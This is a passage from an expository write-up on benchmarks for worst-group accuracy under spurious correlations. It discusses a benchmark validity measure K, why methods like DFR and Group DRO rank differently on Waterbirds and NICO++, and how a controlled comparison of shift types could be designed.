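Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and labels of that group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained by ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with the groups reweighted. $K$ is high when the reweighted network gives the right labels much more probability than the ERM network does. The values are small enough to suggest that $K$ is averaged over examples. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, the 1.32 for Waterbirds means that the reweighted network gives the right label about 3.7 times the probability that the ERM network gives it.

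$K$ changed as intended when the researchers altered the datasets. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Replacing reweighting with Group DRO gave almost the same values of $K$ (the two sets had a correlation of 0.97). The researchers also built two datasets as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants has photographs from Asia and Europe, and the continent is too hard to recognise in them to be a useful cue.

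| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM's group accuracies | Spread of WGA over methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
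| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The last column shows how fast a benchmark's agreement with the others declines as the difference in $K$ grows. For Waterbirds, the correlation with another benchmark's results drops by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$.

The researchers conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the third. MultiNLI's failure matters for the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues because Group DRO's lead there came from that dataset.

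Some of these verdicts depend on small differences. Animals vs. Plants passes the second requirement with a spread of 2.96 points, and ImageNetBG fails it with 2.16. The third requirement also depends on $K$, which needs group labels and becomes less informative as errors in them increase. $K$ is also specific to a network. For example, BERT relies on patterns that RoBERTa does not. A value from an image model therefore cannot be compared with one from a text model.

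CelebA passes all three tests, but the researchers argue that nobody should use it as a benchmark, because it ties hair colour to a binary gender that annotators judged from photographs.

#### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

The researchers propose calculating $K$ for a new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the nearest value, and using the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one, and compared it with two simpler rules. One rule uses the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was Group DRO. The other uses the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, which was resampling the groups to equal size.

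They report that the nearest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including one tie with resampling. However, the rule gained an average of only 0.35 points of WGA over always using Group DRO. Compared with always resampling, it lost an average of 0.49 points, mainly because it picked a method for MetaShift that was 7.7 points worse. On this evidence, resampling is as good a default as matching by $K$, and much simpler.

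### Why two benchmarks can rank methods differently

The same researchers began with results published by Yang and colleagues, which disagreed between datasets. DFR had the highest WGA of all methods on Waterbirds, 91.0%, but the second lowest on NICO++, 23.7%. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 classes of everyday objects in six contexts, such as on grass or in dim light. Across all methods, WGA on Waterbirds was negatively correlated with WGA on NICO++.

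The same pattern appears more clearly in AGA. DFR has the highest AGA on Waterbirds, 92.1%, and the lowest on NICO++, 75.3%, where ERM has 84.0%. AGA is a useful check on NICO++ because WGA there is extremely noisy. WGA is the minimum over about 350 groups, which were meant to have 50 test images each. Several methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 images, so some groups must have a different number, probably fewer. A handful of photographs could therefore cause a low WGA on NICO++, but they could not cause a deficit of almost nine points in AGA.

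However, the reversal depends on which labels are available. Those results come from a setting with attribute labels for both training and validation. When Yang and colleagues withheld these labels, DFR had the highest WGA on both datasets (89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++), possibly because it then had to balance its retraining data over 60 classes instead of hundreds of tiny groups. The top method also changed when the researchers who had noticed the disagreement repeated the experiments and selected models on validation data. LISA then led on Waterbirds, and focal loss, which puts more weight on hard examples, led on NICO++.

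The ranking of methods also differs between text datasets. In the results with attribute labels, CVaR DRO, which concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, scored lower than JTT on MultiNLI (63.0% vs. 69.1%) but higher on CivilComments (68.7% vs. 64.3%).

#### Different kinds of shift

One reply is that such benchmarks test for different things, so they don't contradict each other. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift between training and test data: a spurious correlation, rare attribute values, rare classes, and combinations of class and attribute that never occur in training. They list the first three for Waterbirds and the last three for NICO++. On their 0-to-1 scale, the association between attribute and label is 0.67 in Waterbirds and 0.04 in NICO++, so NICO++ has little spurious correlation for DFR to remove.

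Their experiments on the parts of a network support this reply. They balanced the data either for the last layer only or for the layers below it, and averaged the change in WGA over the datasets dominated by each kind of shift:

| What they balanced | Spurious correlation | Rare attribute values | Rare classes | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |
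| Layers below | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

DFR retrains only the last layer, so it should do well on Waterbirds and bring little benefit on NICO++, which is roughly what happened. But the table does not explain why DFR did so much worse than ERM on NICO++. The shortage of retraining images per group may have more to do with that.

The reply is also less convincing for Waterbirds and CelebA, because Yang and colleagues categorize both as spurious correlations, yet results on the two are only mildly correlated. Some other difference between the datasets might explain this, such as Waterbirds having a weak group in each class while CelebA has one in only a single class. But if we treat every disagreement as evidence of another kind of shift, no result could count against the explanation.

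A fair test would have to vary only the kind of shift. Researchers could build four versions of Waterbirds from the same birds and backgrounds: one with the usual correlation, one with some backgrounds that are equally rare in both classes, one with few waterbirds, and one with no waterbirds on land. The total number of training images, the tuning budget and the selection criterion would stay the same. If the kind of shift explains the disagreements, the ranking of methods should change between these versions as the table predicts, but stay the same when only the pictures change, as between Waterbirds and Citybirds.

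The existing results for that last pair are mixed. LISA was best on Waterbirds and reweighting was best on Citybirds, but using reweighting on Waterbirds would have lowered the score by only 0.3 points, and using LISA on Citybirds by 2.0. Whether a two-point gap is meaningful depends on how often the ranking on a single benchmark changes between repeated runs, so the test would need enough random seeds to measure this.
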